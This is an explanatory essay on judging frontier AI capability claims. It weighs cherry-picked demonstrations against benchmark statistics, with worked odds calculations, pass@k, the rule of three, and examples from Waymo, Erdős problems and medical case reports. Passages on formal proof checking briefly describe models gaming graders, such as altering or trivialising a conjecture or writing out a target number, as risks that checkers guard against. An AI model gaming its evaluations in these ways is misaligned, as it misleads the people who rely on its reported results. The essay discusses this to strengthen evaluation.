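# Weighing selected anecdotes against aggregate statistics when judging frontier AI capability claims

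## What kinds of capability claim are there, and what evidence bears on them?

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how often, or with what effect. Buyers, regulators and others who judge such claims mostly rely on two kinds of evidence. One is the selected case, a single success or failure that someone chose to show them. The other is the aggregate figure, such as a test score or a crash rate, which summarises many trials and often comes from the vendor, the company that develops or sells the system. The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions.

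On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, which operates in several American cities, drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The department also cited a Waymo that had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. But Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

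Both sides can be right. According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. That count also pools every kind of driving, while the regulator had to decide about freeway hazards such as work zones. A useful rate for that decision would need the number of work zones the cars had met, not the total of 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may not reflect how the cars drive now. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) identifies the general fault, which is that evaluators treat observations generated for one purpose as evidence for a different claim.

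### Five claims that people run together

The claim that a system "can write software" may mean that it did so once, that it usually does, or that a team works faster with it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

An existence claim holds that a system can do a thing at least once under some conditions. One genuine success proves it, even if the system fails every later attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a sceptic need not trust the company that announced it. Because the progress was AI-assisted, it proves a claim about people and a model working together, which is different from a claim about the model alone. Where no checker exists, the practical doubts are that a person may have helped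 or that the model may have seen the answer in training.

A ceiling claim holds that a system cannot do a thing, even with good prompting, tools and money. One success refutes it, but failures support it only to the extent that testers tried to get the system's best performance through prompts, tools, retries and computing budget, which is called elicitation. A network of ten governments' AI testing bodies cautions in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without elicitation, evaluators may miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings.

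A widely shared question asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that when the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, most recommended walking, but adds that a single question cannot show how broad a weakness is. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried six prompts, twenty times each, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. With the bare question, the model was never right. With a prompt that made it set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time, and with a fuller prompt that also described the user's car and where it stood, it was right every time. The fuller prompt comes close to giving a hint, but the prompt that reached 85% gave none.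 Taking the bare result as proof that the model could not solve the problem would have been a ceiling claim made without trying to elicit a right answer.

Most published figures bear on a rate claim, which holds that a system succeeds a stated share of the time on a stated set of tasks. Such claims are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) uses the phrase "standardized tests" for benchmarks. One failure refutes a claim of perfection but is very weak evidence against a claim of 95% success, which implies about one failure in every twenty tries. At large volumes, even rare faults can produce regular news stories. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a fault that struck one ride in 100,000 would occur about five times a week.

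To confirm or refute a rate claim, a tester needs a reasonably large sample of tasks of the stated kind, chosen without regard to how well the system would do on them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. A tester can know the benchmark accuracy exactly and still be unsure how accurate the model is on the wider class.

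Uplift claims hold that people or organisations do better with the system than without it, which no score the system earns alone can confirm. Testing them requires comparing people who have the system with people who do not, preferably in a randomised controlled trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory, with less clear-cut results. Access cut the time and number of attempts they needed to succeed at cell culture, but participants with and without access rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The study concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much the models help people in the laboratory.

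A trial can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of speed, which can improve while the skill the trial was meant to measure stays the same. A trial that finds no difference is evidence against uplift only for the users, tasks and models it tested.

The remaining kind is the comparison claim, that one system is better than another. It combines two rate claims, and it also requires the same tasks, the same conditions, and a gap larger than chance would produce. The condition that often differs is the harness, or scaffold, the software that feeds a model tasks, gives it tools and collects its answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark, SWE-bench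 Pro, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models under the standardised harness.

Harnesses do not always matter that much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another benchmark on which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models under a single harness spanned 16.8. Most of those results came from single runs, which are noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when a fifteen-task test was repeated with nothing changed, the score went from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two successes. Zhang and colleagues say that papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful.

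Readers can't correct for a good harness by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models under the same two harnesses and found that neither harness consistently helped or hurt. A lead that survives repeated runs under one harness therefore confirms only that the model is better in that harness. If the order flips in another reasonable harness, the broader claim that the model is better overall does not hold.

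### What "the model scored 80%" leaves out

A bare score omits the harness, and it usually also omits who ran the test, how many tries the model had, and which tasks it faced.

Who ran the test matters because vendors tune their own harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, finds that vendors' coding scores for Claude and Gemini models exceed the best results from openly available harnesses by 2 to 4 points. It attributes the gap to better prompts, selection among several candidate answers and more computing, rather than a better model. Vendors' scores do sometimes match those from independent evaluations, which are run by parties that do not sell the system. The research group Epoch AI found such a match on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

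An outside check of Waymo's crash record agreed in direction with the company's own figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute used a different measure and only about 50 million miles, so the difference between its 68% and Waymo's 82% doesn't show that either number is wrong.

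The number of tries can change a score without any change in the model. NAAIMES calls each attempt at a question a trial, and notes that the rule for combining trials affects what the test measures. Kelly and colleagues tested models on elementary tasks that most people find easy. With one try per question, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. When one success among repeated tries was enough, they scored 100%. When a model had to succeed every time, across four closely related versions of the same task, the average was 85.8%. The 100% is evidence for an existence claim, while the 85.8% is more relevant to somebody who plans to leave the system running unattended.

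Scores on the same benchmark may cover different sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, for its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that scored 70% on those 477 problems could have scored anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. An average can also hide wide variation. In the same insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

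The evidence must also support the step from the tasks tested to the wording of the claim. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5's score of 87% on GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer may offer the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, while from the same score one customer may infer that the model can write a research paper and another that it can help with school homework. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers that Reuel co-wrote, reduces the check to three questions: what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. The last question concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

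### Updating by odds

Probability theory has a simple rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a reader. The reader states a belief as odds, then multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if a rival claim is true:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent handles 90% of refund requests correctly, and a manager suspects the true figure is 50%. The manager thinks 50% is four times as likely as 90%, so the prior odds on the vendor's claim are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The manager tests the agent on one old request picked at random, and the agent handles it correctly. That result has a probability of 0.9 if the vendor is right and 0.5 if the manager is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8. The odds on the claim rise to 1.8 to 4, a probability of about 31%. A failure would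 have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and would have cut the odds to 1 to 20.

Ten random requests give much stronger evidence. Nine successes in ten have a probability of about 0.39 under the vendor's claim and about 0.01 under the manager's, a ratio of roughly 40. This moves the odds on the vendor's claim from 4 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour.

Suppose the vendor instead sends a recording of one success. The vendor can get one from an agent that works half the time almost as easily as from one that works nine times in ten, because it can keep trying until the agent succeeds. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and gets closer with every hidden attempt, so the manager's odds should hardly move. But the recording, if genuine, does settle the existence claim, because an agent that could never handle a refund could not have produced it.

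### Selection and denominators

An angler's wall has three photographs of very large trout. They show that the river holds such fish and that the angler can land one, but not what a normal day's fishing brings, because the angler did not display the small fish or the empty days. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way evidence reaches the viewer depends on what it shows. The photographs also leave out the denominator, which is the number of attempts from which the reported cases were drawn. Here, that is the number of days the angler spent fishing.

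The angler's wall of photographs becomes much more informative if the angler explains how they were chosen. If there are three photographs and the angler says, "I photograph every trout over three kilos, and I have fished here for sixty days," the photographs are still selected, but a visitor can work out that the angler has caught an average of one trout that size every twenty days.

Evidence about AI also differs in whether readers know how it was selected. Mehta wrote in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (2026) that the same few stunts had filled the author's social media feed within an hour of the release of OpenAI's GPT Astra, including a copy of the game Minecraft made from one prompt. People who saw the posts could not tell how many attempts had failed. Kelly and colleagues also started from material that people had shared for effect, in their case embarrassing failures, but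 they published their selection rule. A new question entered the set only if at least one model in a named panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers judged the task simple, relatable and shocking to fail. Their set is an aggregate that deliberately favours questions models get wrong, so a reader who knows the rule will not mistake its scores for a rate over everyday questions.

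Aggregate statistics can hide selection as well as a video can. A vendor may run twenty benchmarks and publish the twelve that flatter its model, or try many prompts and report the best result. The resulting table may summarise thousands of trials and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A single task that an auditor picked at random can be better evidence of the model's success rate. For this reason, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried and which they discarded, and that they tune a system on one set of questions and report its score on another.

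## What can one selected success prove?

The manager who received a recording of one well-handled refund learned little about the agent's success rate, because the vendor could have kept trying until a run went well. A short formula shows how much this weakens the evidence.

Let p be the probability that a system succeeds on any one try. It fails that try with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, it fails N of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Unless it fails them all, the presenter has something to show. So:

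chance of having a success to show = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula also covers presenters who stop at their first success, if N stands for the number of tries they were prepared to make.

### How hidden tries weaken a success

Suppose a viewer sees one success and wonders whether it came from a reliable system that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) or was a fluke from one that succeeds once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01). The likelihood ratio is the chance that the reliable system would have a success to show, divided by the same chance for the unreliable one. The table's last column replaces the unreliable system with one that succeeds once in a million tries.

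| Tries made | Reliable system has a success | Fluke has a success | Ratio, reliable to fluke | Ratio, reliable to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 18% | 5.5 | 50,000 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 10,000 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.0 | 2,000 |

A viewer who starts out thinking "reliable" and "fluke" equally likely should be 98% sure of "reliable" after seeing a success from a presenter who made only one try. If the presenter made 100 tries and showed only one success, the viewer should be 61% sure. With 500 tries and one success shown, the viewer should be about 50% sure, the same as before seeing the success.

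Hidden tries weaken the evidence much less in the last column. A rival with a success rate of q has roughly an N × q chance of succeeding at least once in N tries, as long as that product is small, so it catches up with the reliable system only when N gets near 1/q. That takes about a hundred tries for a system that succeeds one time in a hundred, and about a million for one that succeeds one time in a million.

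A selected success is therefore strong evidence that a system can sometimes do a task, but weak evidence of how often. A success picked from 100 hidden tries also favors the one-in-a-hundred system over the nearly hopeless one, by about 6,300 to 1, though the system that produced it could succeed half the time or only once in a hundred tries.

Viewers seldom know N, and it is easy to make a mistake when allowing for that. Suppose a viewer thinks that 1, 20, 100 and 500 tries are equally likely. The right method is to average the chances of having a success to show, then divide. The reliable system has one 87.5% of the time and the fluke about 45% of the time, for a ratio of 1.9. Averaging the four ratios in the table instead gives about 15, which greatly overstates the evidence for the reliable system.

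N also has to include everyone's attempts. If 500 people each try the same stunt once on a new model and only the one who succeeds posts a video, that person can honestly caption it "first try!", but the bottom row of the table still applies.

The assumption that attempts are independent can fail. Some models give nearly the same answer every time, so a hundred attempts are only slightly more likely to produce a success than one. Presenters can get around this by changing the prompt or the task, and each change counts as another attempt.

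In mathematics, most hidden tries come from choosing among tasks. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that with AI discoveries, "successes are announced and failures are not." In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", and they built a test that counts failures too. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a website he runs, which collects the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

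*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that earlier that month OpenAI had released Astra's results on ten open problems, with computer-checked proofs for all ten, while the model was still unreleased. These successes are consistent with the 3% score. They prove that the model can settle some open problems, while the 3% is its success rate on a list fixed in advance, under a known budget. That rate doesn't apply to open problems in general, because Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting ones he could find, and the list excluded problems that AI had already solved.

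The easiest way to check a success that may have been picked from several unreported attempts is to run the prompt again. GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, an undated post about a model that is now old, gives a small example. The model looked at one frame from a Russian news broadcast and linked the words "Bolshaya igra" to the Great Game, the nineteenth-century rivalry between Russia and the West. An AI researcher who saw the answer took it as another sign of general intelligence. On a third run, the model gave the more ordinary and correct explanation, that Bolshaya igra is the name of the talk show.

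If the person doing a rerun promises beforehand to report the result, the rerun can't be selected for its success, so one success restores the full ratio of 50 between the reliable system and the fluke. One failure only halves the odds on the reliable system. The GDELT Project recommends three to five fresh runs and would credit a model with an ability only if most of them succeed. That rule is sensible for a task somebody wants done every day, but too strict for an existence claim, because a model that settles an open conjecture on one run in five has shown that it can.

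### What else can undo a success

The ratio of 10,000 to 1 assumes that the success was real. If the grader wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand, a system that cannot do the task at all has a 9.5% chance of at least one "success" in 100 tries, and the ratio drops from 10,000 to about 10. If instead there is a 5% chance that a person gave the system the key idea, the ratio cannot exceed 20, however few tries the presenter made. For an existence claim, checking one success closely is therefore usually more useful than counting the failures.

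Human help is common in AI work on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts records of this work by how much people contributed. It counts about 60 entries in which AI worked without significant human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work, and about twice as many in which people contributed significantly.

In the same records, another 25 or so entries looked like the 60 at first, with little human help and no known precursor, until somebody found comparable work in the literature. So roughly three in ten of the solutions that seemed unaided and new had a precursor, and that share can only grow as people keep looking. One of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The list of open problems was also out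 of date. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as known.

A success can still have value when it has a precursor. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from a model repeating a solution it has seen to a model combining known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They admit that it can be hard to place a given solution on this spectrum. An agent with internet access may also look up the particular answer instead of working it out.

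Graders can accept invalid solutions or reject correct ones. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. A model could pass by writing out the number itself, so the benchmark uses a second language model to catch this. Another benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs could not be trusted to recognise correct solutions.

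The presenter may also describe the task too generously. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The counterexample is in three dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### Outputs that anyone can check

A formal proof almost eliminates the risk of a grading mistake. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a program called Comparator checks every submission, assuming the model may be trying to cheat. It rejects a proof if the model has altered the conjecture, redefined one of its terms to make it trivially true, or assumed the result. It then rechecks the whole proof with the core of Lean, the language the proofs are written in, without relying on anything that happened on the model's own machine. Luck does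 not matter either, because a proof found by chance is still valid.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Google DeepMind maintains a public library of mathematical statements written in Lean, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have fixed 291 that did not match the intended question. Sometimes the person formalising the question mistranslated it, and sometimes the original left out a condition that specialists take for granted or was itself wrong. When the maintainers run automated provers over the library and inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpected machine proof of an open conjecture may well be a sign that the conjecture was mistranslated.

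An AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements covered seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Every proof was valid, but the count fell because the statements did not correspond exactly to the problems.

One remedy is for someone else to write the statement before anyone has a proof, so that whoever presents the proof cannot change the statement to fit it. The library already had formal statements of the Jacobian conjecture and of the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere, when people announced solutions. Formal proofs of those statements then confirmed both solutions. OpenAI used the library's wording for its proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can break down in finite time.

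A valid proof doesn't show who had the idea, how many other problems the model failed on, or how much the attempt cost. This information is most of what matters when judging the system, though mathematicians who only want the theorem can ignore it.

Working code can be checked less strictly, because a program that runs correctly on some inputs may fail on others. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run, which Claude agents built for about $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, which is hard to fake. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed to the gap between this compiler and one that a competent engineer would write. This success proves that agents can build a compiler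 that handles Linux, but leaves in doubt whether they can build one fit for production. The code also doesn't show how much the human scaffolding contributed. Outside reviewers can miss faults too, as when Apple accepted an agent-built app whose sound switch did nothing.

### When doctors accept a single case

Doctors have long argued about when a single case is enough. They usually want randomised trials, but nobody ran one for insulin in diabetes or for stitches in large wounds. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) examines what such treatments have in common.

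Their smallest example is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covered the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 ten-second periods. They count half a success across those periods, to avoid dividing by zero, and estimate that removal was 1,440 times as fast with the "mother's kiss" as without it. The chance that the bead would have come out by itself in those same ten seconds is about 1 in 720.

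Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is probably real if the rate with treatment is more than ten times the rate without it and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Confounding, some other difference between treated and untreated patients, rarely produces gaps that large. They contrast this with hormone replacement therapy, whose apparent effect was only about twofold and where non-randomised studies badly misled doctors. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has a lower threshold. According to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, it raises its rating by one level for a twofold effect and by two for a fivefold effect, but only when the effect comes from rigorous observational studies.

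The rule depends on a stable background. A lodged bead stays put, while asthma and migraine come and go on their own, so a patient who improves after treatment might have improved anyway. A conjecture that mathematicians have attacked for decades without success is like the bead. Many Erdős problems are not, because hardly anyone had tried them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of those AI solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. They single out three, including the unit distance conjecture, as famous problems with a long record of partial results. The stability of the background depends on how much effort people have spent on a problem, and the number of years it has been open is a poor guide to that.

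Uplift claims rarely meet the tenfold condition. If a company says its assistant makes staff 30% faster, reports from a few delighted users cannot establish it, because the effect is much smaller than the ones doctors were wrong about and people's working speed varies from day to day.

Glasziou and colleagues warn that 1,440 is probably too high, because doctors tend to notice and report successes. The one published series they found had 15 successes in 19 children, and later series, when pooled, had a success rate of about 60%. The single case correctly indicated that the technique works, but gave no useful idea of how often. Selection is a worse problem in AI, because a user can run a prompt a hundred times in an afternoon, whereas children with beads in their noses turn up only occasionally.

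Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some reports of drug side effects need no confirmation because the injury itself identifies the cause. If a patient's kidney stone consists almost entirely of the drug, the drug caused it. A stone containing only a little of the drug does not prove this, since the drug may have settled on an existing stone. Even when the cause is certain in one patient, they say, only further studies can show how large the risk is.

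This condition carries over only in part. A kidney stone shows both that there is a stone and what made it, but a Lean proof shows only that the theorem is true, not whether the model, a person or an old paper supplied the idea. The closest equivalent to a laboratory analysis of the stone is a complete log of the run, including every prompt and human intervention. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people intervened, and publishing the logs so that outsiders can check. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell an AI discovery from a human one in which the AI played a minor part.

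Rerunning an AI model in a fresh session is usually safe and cheap, whereas giving a patient a drug again to test a suspected side effect, as doctors sometimes do, can be dangerous. However, outsiders cannot rerun a model that the vendor has not released.

Vandenbroucke (2001) defends single cases more generally in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, arguing that case reports are good at picking up new things but less good at showing which of them should change a doctor's decisions. In a review he cites, 35 of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects turned out to be clearly correct. We can't assume AI demonstrations are as reliable, because doctors reporting side effects are not usually selling anything. But an unexpected AI success is still a reason to run a proper test, and it may also be a reason to act if the claim that matters is only that something can happen. *Post-marketing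 withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were part of the evidence in 71% of the withdrawals it studied. Evidence that a drug can destroy a patient's liver may be enough to take it off the market before anyone knows how often it does.

A few cases can support a claim about a success rate if nobody picked them for their outcomes. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a trial of dostarlimab, a drug for a particular kind of rectal cancer, in which all of the first 12 patients responded completely. If the true response rate were below 78%, the chance of that result would have been less than 5%. If the 12 successes had been picked from an unknown number of patients, they would not have supported any such lower bound on the response rate.

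### Reporting a success with its denominator

A demonstration can be real evidence of a system's success rate if the presenter truthfully discloses the number of tries. A first success on the third try is about 13 times as probable for the reliable system as for the fluke. A first success on the sixtieth try would practically rule out the reliable system.

AI researchers have a standard measure that builds this in. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, which for a single task is the formula from the start of this section with the number of tries in the open:

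pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs would contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the pass@5 estimate is about 45%.

Over a whole benchmark, testers average this figure across the tasks. Reporting it for several values of k can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. For example, one model might have a 10% chance on every task, while another always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at ten tries the first reaches 65% and the second is still at 10%, so more tries help only a buyer of the first model.

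A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which of the k answers is right. Lean, a proof checker, can pick the one valid proof out of a thousand attempts with almost no human effort, but someone would have to read a thousand drafts of legal advice to find the right one. Pass@k therefore overstates how useful systems are on tasks where answers take a lot of work to check.

Reporting cost as well as the number of tries addresses much of this problem. For one-off successes, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k for large k, or the success rate per dollar of budget. In their survey, the reported costs of long real-world tests ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear link to task difficulty. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, Astra could have spent at most $20,400 on the 68 problems, so its two solutions cost an average of at most $10,200 each, counting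 the failed attempts.

If each try costs the same, the average cost per success is the cost of one try divided by the success probability p. A $1 try that works once in a hundred times costs $100 per success, and a $60 try that works half the time costs $120, so the unreliable system looks slightly cheaper. But if a person has to spend $20 checking each answer, the unreliable system costs $2,100 per success and the reliable one costs $160.

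## What can one failure prove?

One question in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of elementary tasks, shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam. The answer is four, and Kelly and colleagues report that models from several companies get it wrong. One wrong answer refutes any claim that a model never makes mistakes. It also counts against the claim that a model can do every easy thing a person can do, though less decisively, because people sometimes miscount too. The evidence is stronger if the model is still wrong when someone repeats the question, or if hardly anyone would make the same mistake.

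One failure doesn't rule out that the model is right 99% of the time, or that it could answer this same question correctly with a better prompt, more time or a tool for zooming in on the picture.

How much a failure should lower a reader's estimate of an AI's accuracy depends on how the reader came across it. Suppose a reader is unsure whether an assistant answers 99% of questions correctly or only 90%. The reader picks one question at random, and the assistant gets it wrong. The chance of this is 1% if the assistant is 99% accurate and 10% if it is 90% accurate, so the odds that it is 99% accurate fall to a tenth of what they were.

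If the reader instead sees a wrong answer that a stranger posted online, the odds should hardly change. In a million conversations, the better assistant would give about 10,000 wrong answers and the worse one about 100,000, so either would give someone a wrong answer to post. This is the problem of hidden tries in reverse, and the public makes far more attempts than any presenter. Even an assistant that failed on average once in a million conversations would have a 99% chance of failing at least once in five million.

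A screenshot can also leave out an earlier instruction to answer wrongly. Repeating the question twenty times in fresh sessions addresses both problems. If the assistant fails only once, the post showed an occasional slip, but if it fails fifteen times, the post showed a real weakness, whatever the poster's reasons for choosing it.

### How many clean runs support a claim of reliability

A tester who sees no failures at all still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails a share f of the time, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of f at which this probability drops to 5%:

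(1 − f)^n = 0.05

When f is small, (1 − f)^n is close to e^(−fn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly:

f ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4,700 trials. One failure in a known number of random trials therefore makes the claim harder to support but doesn't refute it.

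The shortcut gives too high a bound when n is small. For five passes in five trials it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, so a model with that record could still fail the task nearly half the time.

The rule explains why a record with no disasters can prove little about rare ones. *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars up to the end of 2024. The upper bound is therefore 3/50, or 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had about 0.022, so Waymo's record is compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles and acknowledges that this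 is still not enough to compare fatalities.

By the same rule, a system that fails all n trials probably has a success rate below 3/n, but this bound applies only to the prompt and tools that the tester used. In Jo's car-wash experiment, the model answered the bare question wrong in all twenty trials, which put its success rate on that question below about 14%, though a different prompt raised it to 85%.

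### "Did not" and "cannot"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran into this difficulty on a larger scale in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They compared reasoning models, which write out their work at length before they answer, with similar models that answer more directly. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the other three, the player swaps rows of checkers, rearranges stacks of blocks, or ferries pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

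On easy versions, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models pulled ahead on moderately hard versions. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not prevent this collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay the collapse but run into the same fundamental limits.

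*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared in reply the same month. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked Anthropic's Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The reply makes two main objections. The first is that the graders required every Tower of Hanoi move to be written out, and models were running into limits on output length. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the fifteen-disk solution, the models supplied one. The second objection is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the graders had marked models wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle.

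Critics answered that the reply left some failures unexplained. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that some models were already failing with eight disks, which need only 255 moves, well within the output limits. Models also went wrong after a few moves in river-crossing puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then reran two of the puzzles. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the test included only solvable versions, so their earlier collapse was mostly an artefact of the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still stumbled at around eight disks even when they worked in stages so that no single answer was too long, so that collapse was partly a real weakness.

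*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues, reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, solved a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks despite that weakness. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to fresh copies of the model and accepted an answer when it was far enough ahead in a vote. The copies rarely made the same mistake at the same step, so the voting removed the errors. People designed this harness and supplied the strategy, so the result does not prove that the model could plan the solution alone, but it does refute the claim that language models cannot carry out such a long task.

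Newer models have since produced valid proofs of open conjectures, in which one wrong step would invalidate the whole argument. These proofs are hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit on reasoning. The narrower finding that several models from early 2025 lost track of long puzzles when they worked in one pass still holds. A careful report of a failure gives the model, prompt, budget and date, and it remains true that the model did not succeed under those conditions. Saying that AI cannot do a task is reasonable only after people who wanted the system to succeed have tried different approaches and failed, and a later model can still prove that claim wrong.

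### Measuring reliability by repetition

Users can learn to avoid tasks that a system always fails, but not failures that occur at random. Running each benchmark task only once doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The chance of at least one random failure also grows with the length of a job. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

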